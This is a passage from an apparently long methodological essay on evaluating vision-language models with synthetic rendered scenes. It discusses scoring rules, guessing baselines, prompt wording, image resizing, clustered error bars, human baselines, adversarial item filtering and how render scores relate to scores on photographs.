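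| Model | One picture, yes or no | Two pictures, exact list | Seven independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77% | 35% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 70% | 24% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Small | 78% | 3% | 18% |
| PerceptionLM 8B | 85% | 2% | 31% |

GPT-4o did better than this calculation predicts, so its drop from 77% to 35% doesn't by itself show that it has trouble comparing pictures. PerceptionLM did far worse than predicted, so something other than the scoring rule must have lowered its score.

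These assumptions are rough. A model's errors probably cluster in the harder pictures, which leaves more lists without an error and raises the score, but the model also has to judge each object in both pictures, which lowers the score. No plausible correction explains PerceptionLM's 2%, though. At 85% accuracy it would make about one error per list, so 98% of the lists could contain an error only if the errors were spread almost exactly one to a list.

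PerceptionLM may be bad at comparing pictures, but it may also have copied the example at the end of the prompt, "Answer: A, B, C". Ross and colleagues print 20 randomly chosen errors, and both of PerceptionLM's are "A, B, C", as are one from LLaVA-OneVision and one from DeepSeek-VL2. In all four cases, one of the three letters stood for "No objects are in common", so the answer contradicted itself. A model that always copied the example would score up to 1.8% if the options are in random order (own calculation), which is about what PerceptionLM scored.

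The test also differed slightly between models. PerceptionLM received the two pictures joined into one because it wasn't trained on several images at a time. GPT-4o answered with the names of objects instead of letters. A builder can check for copying by changing the letters in the example and seeing whether the answers change too.

### Scoring each object

Exact-match scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers. Reporting a second score that counts each object separately fixes this. The 20 printed errors all earned zero points, but 92 of their 140 judgements about objects were right (own count). In one, Llama 4 Scout found the fake fruit, the cast-iron pan and the shoes, and missed only the vase.

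Accuracy per object needs a baseline too. In these 20 items, a model that named nothing would have classified 74 of the 140 objects correctly, so precision and recall are better measures to report. The models found 28 of the 66 shared objects, a recall of 42%. They named 38 objects in total, of which 28 were shared, a precision of 74%.

Most of the mistakes in this small sample were omissions, although Ross and colleagues emphasise hallucination, in which a model names objects that aren't there. Their second measure divides the number of wrongly named objects by the number of options, so a model that names nothing gets a perfect result. In MIMIC, Das and colleagues instead score by type of answer, marking single answers right or wrong and giving lists an F1 score.

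Checking answers object by object can also reveal errors in the benchmark. One of the 20 recorded answers lists a mouse, a keyboard and "No objects are in common", which is contradictory.

Exact-match scoring is useful when a partly right answer is worthless, such as when a robot must pack exactly the items on an order. However, exact-match scores aren't comparable with scores for single judgements.

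### Scores near zero and scores from guessing

On Common-O Complex, which has 8 to 16 objects per scene, no model scored above about 1%, according to the paper's text. The best score in the results table is lower, at 0.1%, or about 13 of the 12,600 items (own calculation).

Such scores can't rank models. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, LlamaV-o1 and Llama 3.2 tie for first place in that table, but they scored 13%, 9% and 5% on the main set. Llama 4 Scout scored 35% on the main set and zero in that table. A few lists that were right by luck, or a slightly different way of reading the answers, could reorder the whole table.

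The builder can avoid this by making several levels of difficulty. The scene record makes it easy to produce items with two, three, four or more objects, and a graph of scores by level shows where each model starts to fail. Longer lists are also harder to get completely right. Under the same simple assumptions as above, a model needs to be 91% accurate per object to get half of all seven-object lists right, and 96% accurate for 16-object lists (own calculation).

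A pilot with a few models of different strengths shows which difficulty levels separate them. An item that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each item along with the performance of each AI model.

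Scores also need to be compared with what random guessing would get. Guessing gets 50% on Common-O's control. On the main test, seven objects allow 128 possible lists, counting the empty one, so guessing gets 0.8%. The usual correction for guessing lowers GPT-4o's control score from 77% to roughly 55% and leaves its main test score at roughly 35%, which halves the gap (own calculation).

### The wording of the question

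Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, tested how much a score depends on the way the question is put. Their dataset, TableTest, has 4,032 rendered pictures of two objects side by side on a table, such as a blender and a cupcake. The models could name at least 96% of the objects when they saw them one at a time. Khemlani and colleagues then asked which object was on the left in eight different ways. These are the results for two of the models on six of them:

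| Task | Guessing | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a statement is true or false | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| Choose a true statement from four | 50% | 86% | 84% |
| Choose a false statement from four | 50% | 44% | 43% |
| Answer "Is the A to the left of or to the right of the B?" | 50% | 98% | 85% |
| Fill in "left" or "right" | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Fill in the names of both objects | near 0% | 26% | 39% |

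Idefics2 scored 9 points higher than Llama 3.2 on the true-or-false question but 13 points lower on the either-or question, so using only one of them would have changed which model seemed better. Neither model could reliably choose a false statement about the same pictures, so that task probably measures how well a model handles the instruction.

A third model, InstructBLIP, correctly filled in "left" or "right" 92% of the time when the sentence began with the object on the left, but only 12% of the time when it began with the object on the right. It was evidently answering "left" nearly every time. Testing both orders gave a fairer score of 52%.

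These were fairly small models, and newer ones are probably more consistent. Prompt wording seems to have mattered less for Common-O. Ross and colleagues tried three prompts with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which scored 13.6%, 11.3% and 12.5%. They saw no meaningful difference, although the best prompt gave a fifth more correct answers than the worst (own calculation). They didn't report this comparison for PerceptionLM, where the wording might have mattered most.

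A builder should choose three or four wordings of the prompt before seeing any results, run every model on all of them, and report the average and range of each model's scores. Picking the best wording for each model afterwards favours whichever model the builder spends the most time on. It also helps to report separately how many answers were in the wrong format.

### How large the picture is when it reaches the model

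A model may not receive the image the builder made. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured what four companies' models receive when someone sends a large image. Recent Claude models get a version at most 2,576 pixels long, and Gemini converts every image into a limited number of tokens, the units a model reads. OpenAI's default setting keeps the full size but rejects very large images with an error.

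Vohra and Xu measured how much detail this loses by printing five-character codes on plain grey images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half the codes when the capitals were 4.2 pixels high on an image 1,024 pixels wide. On an image 8,000 pixels wide, the capitals had to be 12 pixels high for it to read half.

Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs, and counted a rejected photograph as a wrong answer. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 50.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%. But the service had rejected 215 of the photographs before they reached GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 79.0% on the rest. When they cut the photographs into as many as nine overlapping tiles and sent the tiles with an overview, the two models scored almost the same, at 83.7% and 83.5%.

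Making all pictures the same size doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) enlarged the images in 1,000 existing questions, which adds no information. Several models did better at one and a half times the original size and worse beyond that, while others got worse immediately. Making an image long and narrow by adding white space along one side lowered accuracy by 5 to 18%.

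A builder can test whether picture size limits the scores by shrinking the pictures in steps. *MM-OptBench* (2026), which asks models to set up optimisation problems from text and images, did this with three models. Their average accuracy was 16.1% at full size, 16.8% at four fifths of the width and height, 15.6% at three fifths, 11.0% at two fifths and 2.4% at one fifth. The full-size pictures therefore had more detail than the models needed to reach that accuracy. If accuracy had dropped at the first step, some of the errors at full size would probably have come from missing detail too.

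For composed scenes, the simplest solution is to render images small enough that no service shrinks them, such as 1,024 by 768 pixels, and to make the targets large enough to recognise at that size. Das and colleagues, for example, left out images with objects that covered less than 5% of the image.

### Error bars when items share scenes

Ross and colleagues give standard errors of less than 0.02% for Common-O's scores. The percent sign must be a mistake, because even with 10,586 independent items, a score of 35% would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points (own calculation). If the published figures are proportions, the standard errors are 1 percentage point for GPT-4o's score of 35% and 2 points for its score on the control.

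Common-O's items aren't independent, however, because each picture appears in several items and the photographers took many pictures of the same few objects. If a model can't recognise a certain candle snuffer, it may fail every item that contains it. A thousand such items therefore give less information than a thousand items that each have their own scene.

Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* how to correct for this with clustered standard errors. The usual formula uses only the variation in scores from item to item. The clustered version also adds, for every pair of items in the same group, the product of their differences from the average score. If items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

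For groups of equal size, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of items per group and r is the correlation between the scores of two items in the same group. In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 scenes with ten items each, a model scores 35%, and r is 0.3. The factor is 1.9, so the margin of error is about ±5.7 points instead of ±3.0 (own calculation, 95% confidence intervals).

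An alternative is to repeatedly draw whole groups at random and measure how much the score varies. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can do this. In Common-O, each item has two pictures and so belongs to two groups. The safest choice is to put all items made from the same set of objects in one group. Renders that mix the objects freely may not divide into such sets, so an item generator should create separate sets from the start.

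When two models answer the same items, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each item and then the standard error of those differences. This removes the variation the models share because they tend to fail on the same items. If both models in the invented example had a standard error of 1.5 points and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference would be 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 if the scores were uncorrelated (own calculation, ignoring the groups). No method can separate Llama 4 Scout (35.12%) from GPT-4o (35.11%) on Common-O, though, because their scores differ by only one item.

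### What people score

Whether a model's score of 35% is poor or impressive depends on what people would score. The four people who checked 100 of Common-O's items were all authors of the paper. They already knew the objects and their odd names, so someone who had never seen the name "fakefoodcan" might do worse.

Their 84% is also a rate of agreement, and people can agree on a wrong answer. With 100 items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 90% (95% confidence interval, own calculation). If the 84% refers to whole lists of seven objects, people agreed on about 97.5% of single objects (0.84^(1/7), own calculation). Exact-match scoring would then lower people's scores too, and the realistic maximum for a model would be closer to 84% than to 100%.

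Human scores vary a lot between benchmarks. On ContraSense, Lin and colleagues report 96% for people and about 60% for the best model, so people can answer nearly all the questions. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, reports 65% for people and 41% for the best model when they answer in their own words. People missed about a third of those questions, so the builder needs to find out whether the questions are hard or the recorded answers are doubtful.

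Khemlani and colleagues assumed that people would get nearly everything right on TableTest. That assumption is reasonable for two objects on a table, but it is easy to check. A useful human baseline comes from people who didn't build the benchmark and who see the same pictures as the models, at the same size, with the same instructions and scoring.

### Keeping only what a model gets wrong

Builders can also make a benchmark hard by keeping only the items a strong model gets wrong, much as ImageNet-Hard does. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates this for generated pictures. GPT-5.4 writes specifications, and image-generation models draw or edit the pictures. Gemini 3.5 Flash then answers the questions, and the program removes every item Gemini gets right. People check the remaining items and can reject an item, fix its answer or repair parts of its picture.

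The resulting benchmark, SABRE-Prior, has 1,000 questions about 600 images. The questions test whether a model answers from the picture when the picture shows something unexpected, such as a toaster in a laboratory or a chair with five legs. Six models averaged between 17.8% and 31.3%.

An invented example shows what this selection does. Three models each answer 80% of 1,000 candidate items correctly, and the builder keeps the 200 that the filtering model got wrong:

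| | Filtering model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 candidates | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The 200 items kept | 0% | 60% | 35% |

All the scores drop because the filter removes items that are easy for most models. The filtering model's score drops to zero by design. Model B's score drops further than Model A's because Model B shares more of the filtering model's mistakes, perhaps because the two were trained on similar data. As a result, the benchmark ranks three equally good models far apart.

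The scores also don't show how often models fail. If the filtering model had answered 98% of the candidates correctly, the builder could have generated 10,000 of them, kept the 200 failures, and again reported a score of zero.

Lan and colleagues roughly estimate how many candidates survive each stage of building Context, the part of SABRE-Prior that puts unexpected objects in familiar scenes. Out of 100 candidates, about 50 pass the filter and reviewers keep about 40 of those. If the 50 candidates discarded by the filter were all sound, Gemini 3.5 Flash would have failed about 40 of 90 sound items, or 44% (own calculation), whereas it scored zero on the final version of Context. A builder could measure the filter's effect properly by having people check a random sample of candidates before filtering and testing all models on that sample.

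Gemini 3.5 Flash came fourth of six on the whole benchmark, with 22.3%, but it had the best score on counting parts such as chair legs. Reviewers' corrections after the filter may explain the counting score. If the specification asked for a chair with five legs and the picture had six, the model's correct answer of six would count as wrong and the item would pass the filter. Once a reviewer changed the recorded answer to six, the model's answer would count as right.

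Strict scoring lowers the results as well. Each Context case has an original picture, say with a roll of masking tape on a shelf, and an edited one with a bagel in its place. A model must answer four questions correctly to get the point:

| Question | Correct answer | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: is the tape visible? | yes | 97% | 99% | 72% |
| Original: is the bagel visible? | no | 82% | 67% | 94% |
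| Edited: is the tape visible? | no | 0% | 3% | 33% |
| Edited: is the bagel visible? | yes | 86% | 82% | 52% |
| All four correct | | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Random guessing would get all four right 6% of the time, so the bottom row makes the models look no better than chance. The other rows show that the models usually see the bagel but still report the tape it replaced. Gemini 3.5 Flash averages 66% over the four questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 63% (own calculation).

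Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest overall average mainly because of one part in which the picture never contains the requested information. Always choosing "unknown" would score 100% there. Claude chose it in 58% of the items, twice as often as the next model. Without this part, Gemini 3.5 Flash would lead with 26% (own calculation). The models also had to answer immediately and in a few words, with extended reasoning switched off where the settings allowed it. This probably hurt them on counting.

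Lan and colleagues compare SABRE-Prior with five older tests of the same weakness. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 90% on VLind-Bench, 82% on both PhD-CCS and HallusionBench, 70% on ViLP and 60% on VLMBias, but 22% on SABRE-Prior. They take this as evidence that their method finds weaknesses that older tests no longer expose, though they acknowledge that the scoring differs and that the filter lowered this model's score. The items were also hard for the other five models, which had no part in the filtering and all scored below 32%. But Lan and colleagues didn't run those models on the older tests, and any test becomes harder if the builder keeps only the items that a strong model fails. For a fair comparison, they could put the older tests through the same filter.

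To check whether flaws in the generated pictures caused the errors, they also edited real photographs to change the number of parts in the same way. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 30% right on the edited photographs (6 of 20) and 26% on the generated pictures (26 of 100). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the usual formula for error bars with fewer than a few hundred items. A method better suited to small samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52% for the edited photographs (own calculation). The photographs could therefore be considerably easier than the generated pictures, and a control with 20 items would probably not detect the difference.

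## Comparing results on synthetic scenes and on photographs

If a model scores 60% on rendered scenes, most readers will want to know what that means for photographs. They could be asking whether the model would also score about 60% on photographs, whether the models that do best on renders also do best on photographs, or whether models fail on both for the same reasons. A yes to one doesn't imply a yes to the others.

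In this invented example, five models answer the same questions about 200 renders and 200 photographs:

| Model | Renders | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% |
| B | 71% | 84% |
| C | 65% | 82% |
| D | 52% | 75% |
| E | 40% | 66% |

The models rank in the same order on renders and photographs, but they score 18 points higher on photographs on average. Render scores therefore underestimate how well every model does on photographs, especially the weakest. They also exaggerate the differences between models, with A leading E by 40 points on renders and 24 on photographs.

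The table doesn't show why a model misses an object. Model C may miss the rubber duck in a render because the duck is as big as a remote control, and miss it in a photograph because a candle partly hides it. A fix for one problem wouldn't help with the other.

### Measuring whether the order holds

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. If no two models tie, it is

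1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. In the example every d is zero, so the correlation is 1. If B and C changed places on the photographs, it would be 0.9.

If five models rank in the same order on renders and on photographs, that is only weak evidence that the renders measure what the photographs do. A random order would match only one time in 120, but general ability could also explain the match. Strong models beat weak ones on almost any test, so A would probably also beat E on a chemistry test. A more informative check is whether the renders predict the photograph scores better than an unrelated test does.

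The estimate is also imprecise. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.99 with five models, and 0.76 to 0.96 with 20. The scores have errors too, and the two-point difference between B and C on photographs has a margin of error of about ±7 points (own calculations).

Robotics researchers have the same problem, because testing a robot in simulation is much cheaper than testing a real one. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested nine navigation models on a real robot in a laboratory and in a simulated copy of the room. It used the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores to measure how well the simulation predicted real performance. For success rates, the correlation was only 0.18 with the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, largely because the simulated robots had learned to slide along walls.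 Changing the settings raised it to 0.84.

SIMPLER (2024), a set of simulated tests for robot arms, uses the mean maximum rank violation, which takes into account how much a wrong order matters. For each model, it finds all the others that the simulation puts on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real-world gap among them. It then averages these gaps over the models:

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

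Here N is the number of models, R is the real-world score, and only pairs in the wrong order count. In the example, swapping the photograph scores of B and C would give a result of 0.8 points, while swapping those of A and E would give 19.4 (own calculation). A low value means that choosing a model by its simulated score would rarely sacrifice much real-world performance.

None of these measures detects a difference in level. A simulator that halved every score would still get a perfect result on all three.

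### Common-O and BYO-Eval

Common-O has both staged photographs and renders, and Ross and colleagues found that models generally did better on the photographs. They show the split only in a bar chart of how much each image type contributes to a model's total score. For the stronger models, photographs contribute more than renders despite making up only 45% of the items. If such a model scores 35% overall, this implies more than 39% on photographs and less than 32% on renders (own calculation).

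The gap was smaller for weaker models. If a model gets only 2% of all items right, its scores on renders and photographs can't differ by much, so a small gap doesn't mean that it handles renders relatively well.

Ross and colleagues suggest that the renders may differ from what models saw in training. The renders have floors of green marble, concrete and aluminium, and show objects at relative sizes that are rare in real life. The two halves also contain different objects, and more of the objects with awkward names are in the renders. With so many differences, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to rendering.

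For BYO-Eval, Arnould and colleagues matched renders and photographs more closely. They took 80 of their rendered chess scenes, ten for each number of pieces from one to eight, then rebuilt them on a real board and photographed them. Eight models counted the pieces in both versions. For each model, they averaged the results at each number of pieces and correlated the eight averages for renders with the eight for photographs. The correlation was above 0.99 for six models and above 0.9 for the 4B version of Gemma 3. For the 12B version, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 and the Pearson correlation was 0.75.

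These correlations compare results for different numbers of pieces within one model, so they don't show whether the models rank in the same order on renders and photographs. They would also be less impressive if they compared the models' answers rather than their accuracy, and the paper describes both, because answers rise with the number of pieces. A model that counted every render correctly but counted only half the pieces in every photograph would have a correlation of 1 between its answers.

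The very high values suggest that the paper correlated answers. With eight levels and no ties, swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.976 (own calculation), so a value above 0.99 requires exactly the same order. An identical order is easy to get with answers but would be surprising for the accuracy of six different models. Publishing each model's accuracy on the 80 renders and the 80 photographs would directly answer the questions about level and order.

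### CVT-Bench: the same kind of question about solids and rooms

*CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out how a scene would look from another side. A model receives one view and has to say, for example, whether the chair would be to the left of the table or behind it if the viewer moved a quarter of the way around. The benchmark has 5,703 questions about 100 synthetic scenes of CLEVR-style solids and 6,130 questions about 100 real rooms.

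These are the F1 scores when models received one scene at a time as an image:

| Model | Solids | Rooms | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2 | 82.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.3 | 74.3 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 73.3 | 61.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 OS | 71.8 | 62.8 | 9.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.0 | 62.9 | 8.1 |

The top two models keep their places, but the bottom three reverse their order. This lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.6, although the Pearson correlation is 0.97 and the mean maximum rank violation is 0.8 points (own calculations). The models that changed places were within 2.3 points of each other on the solids and 1.3 on the rooms, so the synthetic half separates Gemini from Kimi well but doesn't help in choosing between Kimi and Qwen.

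The drop in level looks like the cost of moving from renders to real images, but another part of the experiment contradicts this. Vellamcheti and colleagues also gave the models text instead of an image. One version listed the objects' names and the coordinates of a box around each. Another added how the objects were arranged in the original view. Averaged over the five models (own calculation), the scores were:

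| Input | Solids | Rooms | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 78.1 | 68.9 | 9.2 |
| Names and boxes | 84.9 | 74.7 | 10.2 |
| Names, boxes and arrangement | 83.4 | 77.6 | 5.8 |

The drop is about as large without an image, when the look of the room can't affect the score, so most of it probably comes from the layouts and the questions. Only the rooms have questions about what is above or below something else, and models did worse on these. Boxes are also less informative about depth in a room. On a flat tabletop, an object higher in the picture is usually further away, but in a room it may just be on a shelf.

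People found the rooms slightly harder too. Three people answered about 180 questions in each half and scored 84.9 on the solids and 81.8 on the rooms. The models' average on the same scenes fell from 79.9 to 70.7. This comparison is rough because each half had only three scenes.

CVT-Bench gives better evidence about whether models fail for the same reasons. On both the solids and the rooms, models did best on the view they were given and worst after a quarter turn, when left and right become front and behind. They partly recovered after a half turn, which only reverses the directions. Compared with the given view, accuracy on the other views was 17 points lower for the solids and 15 points lower for the rooms. Putting many scenes into one prompt lowered the average F1 score by 20.8 points for the solids and 19.8 for the rooms (own calculation).

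Patterns this similar would be unlikely if their causes were unrelated. Comparing the wrong answers is a stricter test. On the solids, 74% to 82% of one type of wrong answer after a quarter turn leaned towards directions that would be right from the front or the back, and only 4% to 8% made the opposite mistake. If the wrong answers about rooms lean the same way, the models are probably making the same mistake in both cases.

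### Training on synthetic scenes and testing on photographs

*Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (2025), by Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, who also made CIVET, provides evidence from training. The task was to say which of nine equal blocks of a picture contained an object, so guessing would score 11%. The team trained five models on about 1,300 pictures of single coloured shapes on a black background, then tested them on new shapes and on 8,548 questions about COCO photographs. As a control, they trained the same models on about 1,300 COCO photographs with a balanced mix of objects and positions.

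| Model | Shapes, before | Photographs, before | Shapes, after training on shapes | Photographs, after training on shapes | Photographs, after training on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67% | 45% | 100% | 65% | 64% |
| Molmo | 62% | 37% | 96% | 58% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL | 61% | 39% | 99% | 60% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42% | 30% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| CLIP | 12% | 22% | 100% | 22% | 36% |

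Training on shapes (squares and stars on a black background) raised accuracy on photographs of people and dogs by an average of 15 points, compared with 20 points for training on photographs (own calculation).

Rizzoli and colleagues emphasise that training on the shapes worked better than training on the full COCO set of 161,000 questions. This comparison is weak because training on the full set made four of the five models worse. LLaVA-NeXT fell to 0% on both tests, far below chance, so the training had probably damaged something basic, such as the format of its answers.

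The gain on photographs shows that the two tasks have something in common, but part of that may be how positions are labeled. The labels for photographs and shapes follow the same nine-block rule, and the CIVET experiments showed that people don't always use "center" that way. Before training, the models were weakest near the borders between blocks and in the blocks to the left and right of the center. Some models may already have been able to locate the object and learned only which label to use. Asking for the object's coordinates before and after training would show whether they also got better at locating it.

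Whether synthetic pictures make a good test is also a separate question from whether they are good for training. Before training, the models ranked in almost the same order on the shapes as on the photographs (Spearman correlation 0.9, own calculation). This is evidence that the shapes make a good test, although it again comes from only five models. Training on the shapes later did nothing to improve CLIP's results on photographs, but its low score on the shapes before training had correctly predicted that it would do worst on photographs.

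After training, scores on the test no longer predicted results on photographs. CLIP and LLaVA-OneVision both scored 100% on the shapes, but 22% and 65% on the photographs. Most models came close to their best score on the shapes after only about 130 training pictures. So a synthetic test that predicts results on photographs when it comes out may stop doing so once companies train on similar pictures.

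### Do odd scenes measure vision or unfamiliarity?

Critics of synthetic benchmarks say that low scores may only show that the scenes are strange. Almost nothing in a model's training data looks like a duck the size of a remote control next to a volleyball on an otherwise empty marble floor. A model that fails on that scene may still do well on photographs of a kitchen, which are closer to what people will use it for.

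Defenders of synthetic scenes reply that a model can answer questions about ordinary scenes without looking carefully, because forks usually lie next to plates and dogs usually have four legs. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. Their benchmark, VLMBias, contains altered versions of familiar things, such as animals with an extra leg and an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three. Leading models of the time answered only 17% of the counting questions correctly. Newer models do better, as Lan and colleagues found with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

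The critics reasonably reply that five-legged dogs hardly exist, so a model that always answers "four" will almost never be wrong about a real dog. A score of 17% on altered animals therefore doesn't predict how often the model miscounts legs in ordinary photographs.

But defenders can point out that most of the wrong answers in VLMBias were the usual number, as with the six-winged chicken in CDH-Bench. If strangeness merely made the pictures hard to see, the wrong answers should be scattered over many different numbers. Removing the background also nearly doubled accuracy, even though an animal on an empty background is less like an ordinary photograph. And some users need a model to get unusual cases right. For example, an inspector who photographs a wheel to check for a missing bolt is not helped by a model that reports how many bolts such wheels normally have.

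A study of recognition by overall shape, published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026, bears on the same dispute. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, while others showed only a texture, such as fur, or many small copies of the object filling the frame, which kept the inner details but destroyed the outline. All of the more than 200 neural networks tested did worse than people on the silhouettes. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* reports that the models mistook some altered pictures for crossword puzzles.

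In 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* described a test with 40 silhouettes, each filled with the texture of a different object. The network's first answer matched the shape for only five of them. As defenders of synthetic benchmarks argue, ordinary photographs hide this weakness in recognizing shape because shape and texture nearly always indicate the same object.

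Critics can reply that silhouettes are unfamiliar too, and that they remove more than texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that shading and the contours inside an object also convey its shape. For that study, researchers changed the textures of 3D models, which let them keep the shading, and rendered 120,000 images from many viewpoints.

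A fairer comparison uses two pictures that are equally strange. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs with the same local texture but differently arranged parts, so each picture shows a different object. A model has to recognise both objects, and it can't use texture to tell them apart. Results varied widely across the 86 models tested, so not all vision models use shape poorly.

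How a model's results on synthetic scenes compare with its results on photographs may depend on how it was trained. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report networks that match human accuracy in experiments on 3D perception after training on sequences of views and information about the viewer's movement. Most research on this question concerns image-recognition networks, and vision-language models may behave differently.

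Both sides are right, but about different claims. A builder who wants to estimate how often a model will be right in ordinary kitchens needs images of ordinary kitchens. Testing whether the model's answers depend on what is in the picture or on what is usually there requires scenes where the two differ, along with a control for the strangeness of those scenes.

For the five-legged dog, a good control is an invented creature with five legs, because it has no normal number of legs. A model might, for example, give the right number for 20% of the dogs and 75% of the creatures. It can evidently count legs on a strange animal, so its errors on the dogs come mainly from expecting four legs. If it scored 20% on both, the critics' explanation would fit the result just as well.

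### How to match renders with photographs

The safest way to find out what a score on renders says about photographs is to photograph some of the same scenes.

1. Pick about 200 rendered scenes at random. Picking the ones that are easiest to build would favour simple layouts.
2. Rebuild them with the real objects, using the positions in the scene record, and photograph them from the same angle. This is much easier if the builder chose objects that are for sale before making the renders.
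3. Use the same questions, options, picture size and scoring for both versions, and have people answer both. If people also do worse on the renders, some of the gap is due to unclear pictures.
4. Make versions in between that change one thing at a time from render to photograph, and test every model on all of them.

Here are invented results for two models:

| Version of the same 200 scenes | Model A | Model B |
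|---|---|---|
| Original render | 58% | 60% |
| With real relative sizes | 68% | 61% |
| Also with a kitchen counter as background | 69% | 70% |
| Also with realistic light and surfaces | 70% | 71% |
| Staged photograph | 72% | 72% |

Both models start and end with about the same scores, but the main problem was odd sizes for Model A and the empty background for Model B. If a model's answer changes between right and wrong on a fifth of the scenes, a gain of 10 points has a margin of error of about ±6 points (own calculation). The steps of one or two points could therefore be due to chance.

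When correcting the sizes, the builder should keep the target duck the same size and rescale the other objects. Otherwise the duck shrinks in the picture, and its lower resolution may cancel out the benefit of a realistic size. The order of the changes can also matter, since odd sizes may be less confusing on a kitchen counter. The builder can check this by restoring only the odd sizes in the most realistic render.

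Next, the builder compares the failures scene by scene. If a model fails on 60 of the 200 renders and 60 of the photographs, about 18 scenes would be in both groups by chance. An overlap of 45 would show that the same scenes are difficult in both versions. This wouldn't prove that the failures share a cause, because a half-hidden object is hard for any model. The evidence is stronger if the model also picks the same wrong option in both versions, and does so more often than a different model.

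A builder who compares results on renders and photographs should make claims only about the kinds of scenes and the models tested. For example, the builder could write that eight models ranked in nearly the same order on 200 renders and on photographs of the same tabletop scenes, with three to seven household objects each, and that scores were about 13 points lower on the renders. That result doesn't cover streets, crowded shelves or models released later.

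It also does not cover natural photographs, because the builder chose the objects in the staged photographs and made sure they were visible. People who photograph their own kitchens cut objects off at the edge, blur them and leave them in piles. A builder who wants to make claims about such pictures also needs a set of natural photographs, with the same kind of question and labels that several people have checked.
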